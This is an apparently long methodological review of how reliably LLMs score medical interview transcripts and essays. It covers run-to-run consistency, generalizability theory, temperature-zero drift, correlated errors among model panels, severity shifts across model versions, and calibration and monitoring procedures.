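Averaging several runs of one model can be mistaken for averaging several raters, and agreement between the runs can be mistaken for inter-rater reliability. *AI- vs Human-Based Assessment of Medical Interview Transcripts* (2026), by Hiromizu Takahashi of Juntendo University in Tokyo and colleagues, compared repeated model runs with several human raters. Two medical students, three residents and two attending physicians each interviewed an AI patient with leg weakness. Five other physicians scored the seven transcripts on 25 items of the Master Interview Rating Scale, for a maximum of 125 points. Two OpenAI models, GPT-o1 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, scored each transcript five times.

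The ICC across runs was 0.77 for o1 and 0.82 for GPT-5, while the ICC across physicians was 0.38. Takahashi and colleagues concluded that the models' ratings were more reliable. However, the models' figures measure how consistently each model scores the same transcript when it is run again, while the physicians' figure measures how well five different people agree. A fair comparison would need either physicians who each scored the same transcripts several times or different models that each scored them once.

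Consistency still matters, and Takahashi and colleagues call it a hallmark of fair assessment. The five physicians' total scores for one attending physician's interview had a standard deviation of 11.7 points. If only one physician graded each candidate, that much disagreement could easily decide who passes. If one model scores everybody, no candidate gets a stricter grader than another. Takahashi and colleagues also suggest that models may reduce rater drift, halo and contrast effects, though their study did not test this. They recommend letting the model score first while faculty check a random sample, and keeping human raters for high-stakes decisions.

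Using one model exposes every candidate to the same misreadings. If o1 misinterprets a certain way of asking questions, it will probably do so in all five runs, and the error will appear in the ICC across runs as a real difference between candidates.

### Reworking the published scores

The Juntendo paper reports a correlation of 0.98 between o1 and GPT-5 and describes the two models as nearly interchangeable. It also reports correlations with the physicians of 0.90 for o1 and 0.87 for GPT-5. All three are correlations across the 25 rubric items, not the seven interviewees. Some items are harder than others for nearly everybody, so two graders can agree closely about which items earn few points and still disagree about which people did well.

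The paper's average scores for each interviewee allow the more useful calculation:

| Interviewee | Physicians | o1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 48.0 | 46.4 | 46.0 |
| Student 2 | 65.0 | 63.6 | 64.6 |
| Resident 1 | 47.0 | 46.8 | 50.0 |
| Resident 2 | 53.4 | 46.8 | 51.0 |
| Resident 3 | 47.2 | 47.6 | 44.0 |
| Attending 1 | 56.4 | 58.0 | 49.2 |
| Attending 2 | 58.8 | 55.6 | 67.8 |

To correlate the two models, take each score's distance from that model's average. The squared distances add up to 288.2 for o1 and 510.7 for GPT-5, and the products of the paired distances add up to 269.7. The correlation is then:

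269.7 / √(288.2 × 510.7) = 0.70

Seven people are too few to estimate a correlation well. Fisher's transformation, the usual method for finding a correlation's confidence interval, turns 0.70 into 0.87 on a scale where the standard error is 1/√(7 − 3), or 0.5. Converted back, the 95% interval runs from −0.11 to 0.95, so the data are compatible with anything from no relationship to a very close one. Leaving out Student 2 alone would lower the correlation to 0.53.

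In this small sample, each model agreed more closely with the physicians' average than with the other model. Across interviewees, the physicians' averages correlated at 0.92 with o1's (interval 0.56 to 0.99) and at 0.83 with GPT-5's (0.21 to 0.97).

The two models' scores differ by more than run-to-run noise can explain. Given how much the scores varied between runs, the gap between two five-run averages should have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, but the observed standard deviation is 6.6. One possible reason is that o1 scored each transcript separately, while GPT-5 received them in batches of four and three. Attending 2 shared a batch with two weaker interviews and may have benefited from the contrast. Because the grading procedures differed, the models themselves may account for only part of the gap.

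These scores can also be split into variance components. The interviewee variance, estimated from how far the two models' scores rise and fall together, is 44.9. The interviewee-by-model variance, which reflects each model's particular reading of an interviewee, is 18.5. The run variance is 15.7. The ICC across runs counts the interviewee-by-model variance as real differences between people:

(44.9 + 18.5) / (44.9 + 18.5 + 15.7) = 0.80

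This lies between the published 0.77 and 0.82. If the score is supposed to hold for other models too, the 18.5 counts as error:

| Design | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one run | 44.9 / (44.9 + 18.5 + 15.7) | 0.57 |
| One model, five runs | 44.9 / (44.9 + 18.5 + 15.7/5) | 0.68 |
| One model, unlimited runs | 44.9 / (44.9 + 18.5) | 0.71 |
| Two models, one run each | 44.9 / (44.9 + 18.5/2 + 15.7/2) | 0.72 |

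One run from each of two models gives slightly more reliable scores here than any number of runs of one model. The paper reports ICCs of 0.94 and 0.96 for the average of five runs, compared with 0.68 in the table. The figure most comparable to the physicians' 0.38 is 0.57. The models may therefore really have been more consistent than the physicians, but an estimate from seven interviewees and two models from one developer cannot establish this.

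The paper also cites Cronbach's alpha as evidence of the models' consistency (0.81 for o1, 0.86 for GPT-5 and 0.80 for the physicians). Alpha measures how closely the rubric items rise and fall together, which depends heavily on the people being scored. Zhu (2026) showed this in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* with short science answers constructed so that the correct score on every checklist item was known. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 4.72% of the items wrong, yet its scores had a KR-20 (alpha for yes/no items) of 0.5223, almost the same as the 0.5231 for the correct scores.

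In simulations, Zhu raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 by making the answers vary more in quality while keeping the error rate the same. Errors that recur within one answer can also raise KR-20, so a grader with a strong halo effect could have a higher alpha than a careful one. The differences between 0.80, 0.81 and 0.86 are therefore very weak evidence of which grader scored better.

### Prompts, models and runs as facets

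A developer who tests one model with one prompt has no data on how much the scores depend on that choice. Generalizability theory requires varying the prompt and the model as well as repeating the run. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, sets out the design in a tutorial. Every model scores every response under every prompt, several times. In terms of interview candidates, each score is then the sum of these parts:

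score = overall average + candidate + prompt + model + (candidate × prompt) + (candidate × model) + (prompt × model) + (candidate × prompt × model) + run

The prompt and model terms are differences in severity. The candidate × model term is the extent to which models rank candidates differently, and the candidate × prompt term does the same for prompts. The run term also contains any error the design cannot explain. With c for candidates, q for prompts and m for models, the error variance that affects ranking is:

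V(error) = V(cq)/n(q) + V(cm)/n(m) + V(cqm)/[n(q) × n(m)] + V(run)/[n(q) × n(m) × n(r)]

Here n(q), n(m) and n(r) are the numbers of prompts, models and runs. Adding runs reduces only the last term, while adding models reduces every term except V(cq)/n(q).

Kishore applied this method to simulated scores for 120 English learners who wrote to a professor asking for more time. Three simulated models each scored every message five times with each of four prompts, giving 7,200 scores. Kishore chose the variances that generated the data, so the results show how the method works but are not evidence about any real model. The estimated variances were 1.089 for the learners' responses, 0.052 for response × prompt, 0.154 for response × model, 0.072 for response × prompt × model and 0.108 for runs.

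| Prompts | Models | Runs | Scores per response | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 |

Agreement between runs of one configuration (one model with one prompt) was typically 0.93, but the coefficient for a single run was 0.74. A researcher who checked only the agreement between runs would think the scores were much more dependable than they were. Unlimited runs of that configuration would raise the coefficient only to about 0.80. When scores are judged against a fixed pass mark, differences in severity also count as error, and the single-run coefficient drops to 0.67.

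The prompts in such a study must be different wordings of the same rubric, since adding a criterion makes a different test. They can differ in the order of the descriptors, the role assigned to the model or the format of the answer. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings, because three or four give a very imprecise estimate of how much wording affects the ratings.

*How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment* (Jung, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared LLM grader configurations on history-taking transcripts. Twenty-one German medical students each interviewed four fictional patients, and two people with medical expertise scored the transcripts on eight items. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini also scored the transcripts, using two prompts and two settings of temperature, which controls randomness.

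| Comparison | ICC |
|---|---|
| A configuration and its own second scoring | mostly 0.76–0.87 |
| GPT-4o configurations with each other | 0.77–0.91 |
| GPT-4o-mini configurations with each other | 0.60–0.81 |
| The two human raters | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o and the human raters | 0.41–0.57 |
| GPT-4o-mini and the human raters | below 0.20 |

GPT-4o-mini reproduced its own scores fairly well but hardly agreed with the humans at all, and repeated runs alone could not have revealed that disagreement. GPT-4o agreed with the humans about as well as they agreed with each other, though their own agreement was low. On an item asking whether the student's questions pointed to specific causes of the symptoms, the LLMs agreed closely with each other but poorly with the humans, so they may have shared an interpretation that the humans did not.

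Changing the prompt and temperature made little difference to how GPT-4o ranked the students. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), a generalizability study with real data, also found that prompts contributed little variance compared with other sources. The smaller model was less stable. At the lower temperature, telling it to act as a medical expert raised its average score by 0.27 points on the five-point scale, which moved it further from the human average. A developer who switches models can't assume that prompt wording will still matter little.

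### Fixed and random models

A school that has chosen one grader, frozen it and will use it for everyone may object that it has no interest in other models. It is then treating the model as a fixed rater, not one drawn at random from a larger pool. When models are fixed, the variance from their particular readings of candidates counts as signal rather than error. In Kishore's simulation, this raises the coefficient for four prompts and three models from 0.93 to 0.98. If a school fixes both a single model and a single prompt, the only error left is run-to-run noise, and the coefficient is the 0.93 found between runs.

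That is legitimate, but it supports a narrower claim. The coefficient now describes how well this grader would reproduce its own ranking. It is not evidence that another suitable model would agree, or that the grader is accurate.

If the pass mark for the Juntendo interviews had been 52, Attending 1 would have passed with o1's average of 58.0 and failed with GPT-5's average of 49.2. A school that had chosen o1 as its grader would need evidence that o1's scores are closer than GPT-5's to a trustworthy reference. Showing that o1 usually gives similar scores on repeated runs would not justify the result. The physicians' average of 56.4 is closer to o1's, but one interviewee is not enough to choose a model.

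A school can also use a fixed model only until the developer withdraws it. After that, the school has to know how well its results carry over to another model, even if it never intended to claim that they would.

### Temperature zero

An LLM writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always chooses the most probable token, so in principle the same transcript gets the same score every time.

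In practice, repeated runs still differ slightly. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini gave different outputs about a quarter of the time at temperature zero, though a change of wording need not change a score. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes a cause that researchers at Thinking Machines Lab identified. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the computer adds rounded numbers. This changes the totals slightly, which is enough to change the choice when two tokens are almost equally probable. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this kind of variation hardly affected tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 but substantially affected those between 0.2 and 0.8. Scores on borderline checklist items are therefore the most likely to change between runs.

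Such flips can occur even when the ICC is high. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) is the full report of the Cambridge-led essay study, in which three models each marked 165 assignments five times at temperature zero. GPT-5.4's ICC across runs was 0.968, yet it gave 13% of the assignments different degree classes in different runs. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were more consistent, with ICCs of 0.998 and 0.999.

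Even perfect repeatability would not make a score more accurate. Suppose that in 60% of runs at an ordinary temperature, a model credits the candidate in the chest-pain station with asking about family heart disease. At temperature zero, it may give the credit every time. The item is just as doubtful as before, but the scores no longer show it. If the correct score is "not done", the model is now wrong in every run instead of 60% of them.

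In the Juntendo data, removing all run-to-run variance would raise the ICC across runs to 1.00, but the coefficient for generalizing to other models would rise only from 0.57 to 0.71. The 0.71 is optimistic, because a single answer at temperature zero may differ from the average of many ordinary runs. Changing the random seed at temperature zero does not create new raters either, because the seed has no effect when the model does not sample its tokens (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*).

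Some models do not let developers change the temperature. *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message saying that only the default value of 1 is supported. OpenRouter, a model-access service, lists temperature among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores. Developers using such models have to measure the run-to-run variation and, if it is large, average several runs.

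### Why a panel of models is not a panel of independent experts

Using several models is better than rerunning one, but different models may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. This happened more often when the models shared a developer or architecture, and also when they were more accurate. Replacing two weak graders with two strong ones may therefore reduce errors while making the remaining ones harder to detect by comparing the graders' scores.

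The design effect, used earlier for checklist items from the same interview, applies to panels too. With an average correlation of ρ between their errors, n models are worth this many independent judges:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten LLM judges, so together they were worth about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate models, including models from different companies.

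*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reported a correlation of 0.39 between the judges' errors, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. No voting rule could correct those 51, and a reviewer who looked only at disagreements would miss them.

The same formula applies to the five runs in the Juntendo study. If error is measured against the average of many such models, the errors of two runs of one model correlate at 18.5 / (18.5 + 15.7), or 0.54, so five runs give about as much information as 1.6 independently chosen models. This estimate is generous, because any error that o1 and GPT-5 share counts as a real difference between interviewees.

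Overlapping training data are only one plausible source of shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that different types of AI judge, from different vendors, made many of the same errors. It lists several possible causes, including overly literal reading, unstated scoring conventions, shared training, reluctance to award top scores and disagreement among the human raters, but its data could not separate them. An ambiguous rubric can mislead both people and models, so physicians who trained together are not fully independent either.

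Corsi and colleagues looked for shared errors among three models from three companies. The models all marked an assignment too high or all marked it too low in 63.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% expected if their errors were independent. After adjusting for the human mark, the models' errors still correlated at 0.74 to 0.78. These figures probably overstate how much the models share errors, because each assignment had only one human mark. If the human marked a good essay too low, three accurate models would all appear to have marked it too high, and adjusting for a noisy mark does not fully remove this effect. The multiple-choice results are less affected, since an answer key is usually more trustworthy than a single essay mark.

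A panel of models can also be highly reliable but agree only weakly with people. Cong and colleagues had 17 fairly small open-weight models rate 1,600 news summaries. The panel's quality estimates had a reliability of 0.948, compared with 0.859 for eight human raters, but the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.37. With only the seven largest models and the three expert raters, the rank correlation was 0.69. Agreement depended on the choice of models and human raters far more than the panel's high reliability would suggest.

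Averaging models can still help when nobody knows in advance which one will be most accurate. In the essay study, the average was about as accurate as the best single model at each university. But agreement among models does not confirm that a mark is right. The three models agreed with each other most closely at Manchester Metropolitan University, where they agreed least with the human markers.

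### Agreement specific to one model, prompt and institution

The main finding of Corsi and colleagues, published in October 2026, is that agreement with human marks depended on the combination of model, prompt and institution. These are the quadratic weighted kappas between each model and the human markers, with each model using the prompt that had worked best for it on separate practice assignments:

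| University | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Nottingham | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

A validation at Cambridge alone would have favoured GPT-5.4, which had the lowest kappa at both of the other universities. All three models did much worse outside Cambridge, so the university mattered more than the model.

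The researchers tried 27 prompts on each model. Gemini's typical error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks depending on the prompt, while GPT-5.4's ranged only from 8.8 to 9.5. Giving Gemini the full marking rubric increased its error by 1.26 marks on average, but made almost no difference to the other two models. The best prompt was different for each model. It also seemed to differ between universities, but some had as few as 27 practice assignments, so those differences may be due to chance.

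The gap between universities is harder to dismiss. The models were most accurate on middling work, but the universities' different proportions of such work explained only 12% of the difference in average error between Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan. The rest could come from the assignments, the students' writing or the human markers. Because each assignment had only one human mark, the study can't show whether the models marked worse at Manchester Metropolitan or the human marks there were less consistent.

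These were psychology assignments, and the size of the differences may not carry over to clinical interviews. But interviews vary locally in at least as many ways, including the SPs' training, the rubric's unwritten conventions and the transcription software. A medical school that adopts a grader validated elsewhere should therefore test it on its own transcripts against its own trained raters, even if it uses the same model and prompt.

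## Calibrating severity and monitoring changes of model version

A human rater's severity can drift with fatigue during a session or from month to month. A frozen LLM grader doesn't have this kind of drift, but its scores can change when someone changes the grader or the software around it. The company that hosts the model may replace or withdraw a version, a developer may edit the prompt, or the school may update its transcription software. These changes shift scores abruptly rather than gradually, and they can affect every candidate at once.

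An abrupt change in a model can go unnoticed because the model often keeps its name. "GPT-4" covered several versions that behaved differently, as Zhang points out in *Same Name, Moving Target* (2026). On a test of identifying prime numbers, accuracy fell from 84% to 51% between the March and June 2023 versions. Developers who call a model from their own software can often request a dated version, but people who paste transcripts into a chat window usually can't. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* warns that models in chat interfaces change without a change of name.

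Even an exact model version can become unavailable. In *Agreement Between Reasoning-Oriented Generative AI Models and Clinical Educators*, platform updates removed access to both model versions after scoring, so the researchers could not measure how much scores varied between runs.

Editing the prompt can also change the scores. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that short keyword prompts generally worked better than long guidelines for scoring separate traits, while long guidelines often worked better for a single overall score. It suggests that long trait descriptions may lead a model to score too strictly.

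### Severity differences that correlations do not show

The most detailed evidence on the severity of LLM graders comes from essays, not interviews. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) fixed the hypotheses and analysis rules before collecting any data, then had 12 models from four companies score 2,377 essays. Of these, 977 were practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school examination, which awards up to 200 points for each of five competencies. The other 1,400 were English essays from the public ASAP dataset, each already scored by two trained people. Each model scored every essay at least three times, except for one model that became unavailable before it could score the English essays. The audit cost about $460.

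On the Brazilian essays, which were scored out of 1,000, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest averaged 189 points below them. Yet the models' correlations with the human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56. Choosing a grader by correlation would hardly have distinguished between models that would fail very different numbers of students.

The human scores came from websites that mark practice essays, which gave one set of scores per essay and no information about the raters. This makes it uncertain how strict any model was by the official standard, but it doesn't affect the differences between models. On the English essays, the two trained raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the models' averages spread over 15 to 33% of it. A range tends to be wider with eleven scorers than with two, so Sunkavalli also compared standard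 deviations, and the models' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much. The human raters had learned a common standard in training, while the models received only a written rubric.

Differences in severity may matter less for choosing a model than for using its scores. Sunkavalli tested whether correcting for severity would change how models ranked by agreement with the human scores, measured by weighted kappa. Sixteen pairs of models swapped places, but the largest swap involved a difference of only 0.029, and random corrections could produce differences of up to 0.107. The test would have missed a real effect smaller than about 0.11, so this null result does not rule out modest changes in the ranking.

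### What happens when the version changes

In the audit, all five changes from an older model to a newer one shifted severity by more than chance would explain. The table gives each model's average difference from the human scores on the Brazilian essays. A negative number means the model graded more strictly than the humans did.

| Change | Severity before | Severity after | Shift | Correlation with human scores |
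|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | −101 | −56 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −56 | −189 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −127 | −147 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | −148 | −23 | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | +30 | −40 | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 |

Because of rounding, some shifts differ by a point from the difference between the severities shown. The Sonnet models became more lenient with one update and much stricter with the next, so a school can't predict the direction of the next shift from the last one. A school that monitored only the correlation would have thought Sonnet 4.6 slightly better than 4.5, although Sonnet 4.6 marked the same essays 133 points lower.

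Weighted kappa changed measurably after updates in four of the five cases, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that updates would change severity but not kappa. Kappa changed because it partly reflects severity. A large drop is therefore a useful warning for a school that tracks kappa, but it doesn't show whether the grader has become stricter or more lenient, or by how much.

The shifts also depended on the task. Sonnet 4.6 was more lenient than Sonnet 4.5 by about 3% of the scale on average across the four sets of English essays, but stricter by 13% on the Brazilian essays. A medical school therefore can't infer the size, or even the direction, of a version shift from another examination.

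A new model version can change more than a grader's severity. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared old and new versions of three open-weight models on machine-learning research proposals. They ran fixed copies of the models themselves, so the differences came from the models rather than from a hosting company's other software. Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals but more lenient on strong ones, which was not visible in the change in its average score. The third new version, Mistral-Small 3.2, gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote specific comments on each one, so a school that read only the comments would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

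Subtracting a constant can correct a change in severity, but it can't restore a ranking or separate candidates who all received the same score. When Zhang and Yang selected the top 30% of proposals with each model version, between 37% and 59% of the selection changed. Some of this was ordinary variation between runs, since scoring the proposals twice with the same version also changed the selection. Changing versions added 12 to 35 percentage points.

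No published study appears to have rescored the same clinical interviews with successive versions of a model and reported the shift in severity. Hasan and colleagues came closest when they tested SOPHIE's grader by running GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 on the same conversations, but they reported correlations and absolute errors, which don't show whether one version was stricter than another. The Japanese studies in which GPT-4 was lenient and GPT-5.2 severe used different candidates, prompts and rubrics. *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5.1 for automated LUTS scoring* compared two versions on identical texts, but the texts were clinicians' notes and the scores measured patients' urinary symptoms.

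Newer versions do not always agree better with human graders. In *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading*, four OpenAI models graded 902 answers by medical students. Weighted kappa with the human majority was about 0.3 for GPT-4o, 0.54 for GPT-4.5, 0.82 to 0.89 for a model labeled GPT-4o3 in the paper, and 0.77 to 0.79 for GPT-5.

### Calibrating the grader to human scores

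The simplest calibration is to have trained people score some of the transcripts, calculate the grader's average difference from their scores, and subtract it from every score the grader gives. Sunkavalli tested this on essays not used to calculate the correction. The typical error, averaged over the models, was 191 points without calibration. Subtracting the average difference reduced it to 167 with 10 human-scored essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Linear calibration, which also stretches or compresses the scale, reduced it to 154 with 100 essays. A more flexible method that matched the whole distribution of scores did worse, at 178, because it fitted chance features of the sample.

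Most of the benefit thus came from the first few dozen essays, but most of the error remained. This error includes mistakes in the human scores, which no calibration can remove, and the models' misjudgements of individual essays.

Averaging repeated runs can't replace calibration. Most of the models ranked the essays consistently with a single run, and the rest needed two. But in the audit's analysis of variance, differences between models in severity and in how they read particular essays or topics had a variance of 7,764, compared with 1,877 for variation between runs. Even unlimited runs would therefore remove only about a fifth of the total. Sonnet 4.6's typical error was 243 points after averaging three runs. Correcting for its constant severity of 189 points would reduce that error to √(243² − 189²), or about 153.

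Sunkavalli also checked whether any model's scores came as close to one trained rater's as a second trained rater's did. The best model's scores narrowly did so on one of the four English essay sets. On the other three, its error was clearly larger than the second rater's, even though selecting the best of eleven models favored it in the comparison.

Calibration matters most at a pass mark. With a cutoff of 600 on the Brazilian essays, Nova Lite, a strict grader, wrongly failed 56% of the whole set, taking the human scores as correct. Calibration on 100 essays cut this to 10% but raised the share that wrongly passed from 1% to 16%. The calibrated grader still got more than a quarter of the decisions wrong, and Sunkavalli judged none of the models fit to make such decisions alone.

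A correction based on the average can also fail at the pass mark. Suppose a grader compresses the scale, so that its score is 35 plus half the human score. If the human average is 70, the grader's average is also 70, so the correction changes nothing. But a candidate with a human score of 50 gets 60 from the grader, and passes if the pass mark is 60. Subtracting 35 and doubling the result would restore the scale, but it would also double the grader's random errors. Every model compressed the scale on two of the English essay sets, but the pattern was absent on one set and mostly reversed on another. The anchor set for an interview examination should therefore include plenty of performances near the pass mark, where the correction has to be right.

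In the Beijing study of DeepSeek-V3, calibrating the LLM's scores by adding 1.26 points to every total would remove the average difference from the faculty scores, but for 95% of students the two scores would still differ by up to about six points in either direction. A school that calibrated against a single faculty member would also copy that person's severity, so several trained raters should score each calibration transcript.

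A severity correction for one case or rubric may not suit another. When Sunkavalli replaced the five competency scores on the same essays with a single overall score, severity changed by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations, depending on the model. Independently rewording the rubric hardly changed the models' order of strictness in Portuguese but changed it considerably in English.

In Step 2 CS, corrections for human raters' severity could become outdated over months, whereas a correction for an LLM grader can stay valid until something changes and then suddenly be wrong.

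### A monitoring procedure

Monitoring an LLM grader is easier than monitoring people in one respect, because the grader keeps no memory of a transcript between separate runs. The school can use the same anchor set again and again without the grader recognising it. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. **Record the version.** Store the dated model version, prompt, rubric, settings and transcription software with every score. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, recommends documenting the version and distinguishing a vendor's updates from local changes, which may need different checks. In an interview examination, local changes would include new cases and newly trained SPs.
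2. **Build the anchor set.** Choose human-scored transcripts that cover every case and the full range of performance, and keep them out of prompt development. Choose them by their human scores, because choosing them by the grader's earlier scores can create the same false appearance of drift as an unrepresentative sample of old human ratings.
3. **Rescore on a schedule and at every change.** Run the anchors before and after each examination. Before adopting a new version, run both versions while the old one is still available, and keep several runs from each. If the provider withdraws the old version, those stored scores are the only link to it.
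4. **Test the paired difference.** Subtract each transcript's old score from its new one, then calculate the average difference and its confidence interval. Check the ranking and the spread of scores as well.
5. **Recalibrate or stop.** If all the scores have moved by a similar amount, use the human scores to calculate a new correction. If the ranking has changed by more than it does between runs of one version, or if the scores have bunched together, keep the old version or return to human scoring until the new one has passed a fresh validation.

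The school should keep the audio of the anchor interviews as well as the transcripts. If an update to the transcription software made it drop short questions, new candidates would lose credit for them, but rescoring the stored transcripts would show no change because their text is the same. Transcribing the audio again and scoring the new transcripts tests both the transcription software and the grader.

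Sunkavalli also ran a quick check in which every model scored a separate set of 12 essays at temperature 0 at the beginning, middle and end of data collection. The check showed within hours that the provider had cut off access to Sonnet 4. A set this small can detect a missing model or a drastic change, but not a small shift in severity.

For step 5, Zhang and Yang propose specific limits. They would reject a new version if it gave more than half of the anchors the same score, or if it barely separated good work from flawed work. They would rescore everything if the two versions' rankings agreed with each other less than repeated runs of either version do. They set these limits by convention and tested the full rule on only two later model changes. In one, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the rule called for calibration. The new version was 0.45 standard deviations stricter on 48 anchors and 0.73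 stricter on a larger set of ordinary proposals.

Part of that gap may come from the units. The anchors deliberately included very sound and badly flawed proposals, and a wider spread makes the same shift in points smaller when expressed in standard deviations. A school should therefore report the shift in points. It should also rescore a sample of ordinary transcripts when the anchors suggest a change, since the anchors may not be typical.

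Schools can avoid some of the risk. A school that runs an open-weight model on its own computers decides when to update it, though it still has to control the prompt and the rest of the software. A school that uses a hosted model can record the interviews and score them all together after the last one. The model is then much less likely to change partway through scoring, but comparison with last year's candidates still depends on the anchors.

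### How small a shift the anchors can detect

Suppose a school rescores 20 anchor transcripts with a new model version, and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 6 points on a 100-point scale. The standard error of the average difference is 6/√20, or 1.3 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 2.8 points on either side of the average, so the school will normally notice only shifts of about three points or more.

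Suppose that 200 candidates take the examination. Their scores are roughly normal with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 8, and the pass mark is 60. The new model version lowers every score by the same amount.

| Stricter by | Candidates who fail | Chance that 20 anchors detect the shift | Anchors needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 21 | – | – |
| 1 point | 26 | 11% | 285 |
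| 2 points | 32 | 29% | 73 |
| 3 points | 38 | 56% | 34 |
| 4 points | 45 | 81% | 20 |

A three-point shift nearly doubles the number of failures, from 21 to 38, and checking against the anchor set would fail to detect it almost half the time. The 17 additional failures are candidates who would have scored between 60 and 63 without the shift. Their performances and their rank among the candidates are unchanged.

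A shift in severity between model versions is more damaging than a similar difference between human raters because it applies at every station. If ten standardized patients each score one station and their severity has a standard deviation of 3 points, the resulting standard deviation in a candidate's ten-station average is only about 1 point. If one LLM grader scores all ten stations and becomes 3 points stricter, the average falls by 3 points.

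Even if the average difference across the 20 anchors is zero, the interval includes shifts of up to 2.8 points in either direction. The school should therefore decide in advance what shift would be unacceptable and approve the new version only if the whole interval falls within that limit. For a limit of one point, that would take about 140 anchors even if the observed difference were zero.

Averaging repeated runs reduces the part of the variation in the paired differences that comes from noise between runs. Suppose each version's scores for one transcript vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. The noise then accounts for 9 + 9 = 18 of the variance of 36. Averaging five runs from each version reduces the 18 to 3.6, which lowers the standard error for 20 transcripts from 1.3 to 1.0. Further runs would hardly help, so the school would need more transcripts to lower the standard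 error much further.

The results with essays were similar. Sunkavalli found that rescoring 20 essays would detect four of the five version shifts at least 86% of the time. The fifth, the 19-point shift between the Opus models, needed about 100 essays. On average, calibrating on 100 essays would correct the 133-point drop between the Sonnet models almost exactly, but a single calibration could be off by about 13 points in either direction.

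Frequent checks raise more false alarms. Twelve independent monthly tests at the usual 5% level have a 46% chance of raising at least one in a year. When a routine check finds a shift, the school should repeat the check on more transcripts before changing any scores, and hold back results near the pass mark in the meantime.

### Several scores in one prompt

Requesting several sub-scores for one transcript, or scores for several transcripts, in a single prompt saves money but lets one judgment influence another.

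When a rater gives several sub-scores, a general impression can pull them together, an effect called halo. Sunkavalli measured it as the correlation that remained between a rater's sub-scores after a many-facet Rasch model had accounted for essay quality, rater severity and competency difficulty. In the planned comparison, measured halo was higher in the LLMs (an average of 0.26) than in trained humans (0.15), but the LLMs had scored Brazilian essays on one rubric and the humans had scored English essays on others, so the difference may not come from the raters.

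When the models scored the same English essays on the same traits as the humans, the result reversed. On one essay set, the models' median halo was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On another, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. No model showed more halo than the human rater with the higher value on either set. The humans' values were between 0.00 and 0.26 in the earlier analysis, so the measure depends heavily on how researchers calculate it. Sunkavalli ran the second comparison only after seeing the first result, and considers the question open.

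Asking for each competency in a separate prompt roughly halved the models' halo effect, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16. The test covered 125 essays and six cheap models, five of which improved. A school that reports empathy and organisation as separate scores could try using separate prompts and check whether the resulting scores agree better with human ones. This would require more model calls.

Putting several candidates' transcripts in one prompt could bring back the order and contrast effects known from human examiners. When the model scores the fourth interview, it has already processed the other transcripts and written three scores, all of which can affect the fourth score. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored the Juntendo interviews in batches, and the short-answer study also put several students' answers in each prompt.

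Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, measured how the other items in a prompt affect a model's judgments of short student answers and social-media comments. Five small open-weight models judged 2,000 items of each kind, 25 to a prompt. Shuffling the items into new batches changed 11 to 22% of their decisions, and 6 to 15% of the decisions made by four larger models. Trivial changes, such as renaming the items or rewording the instructions, had much less effect.

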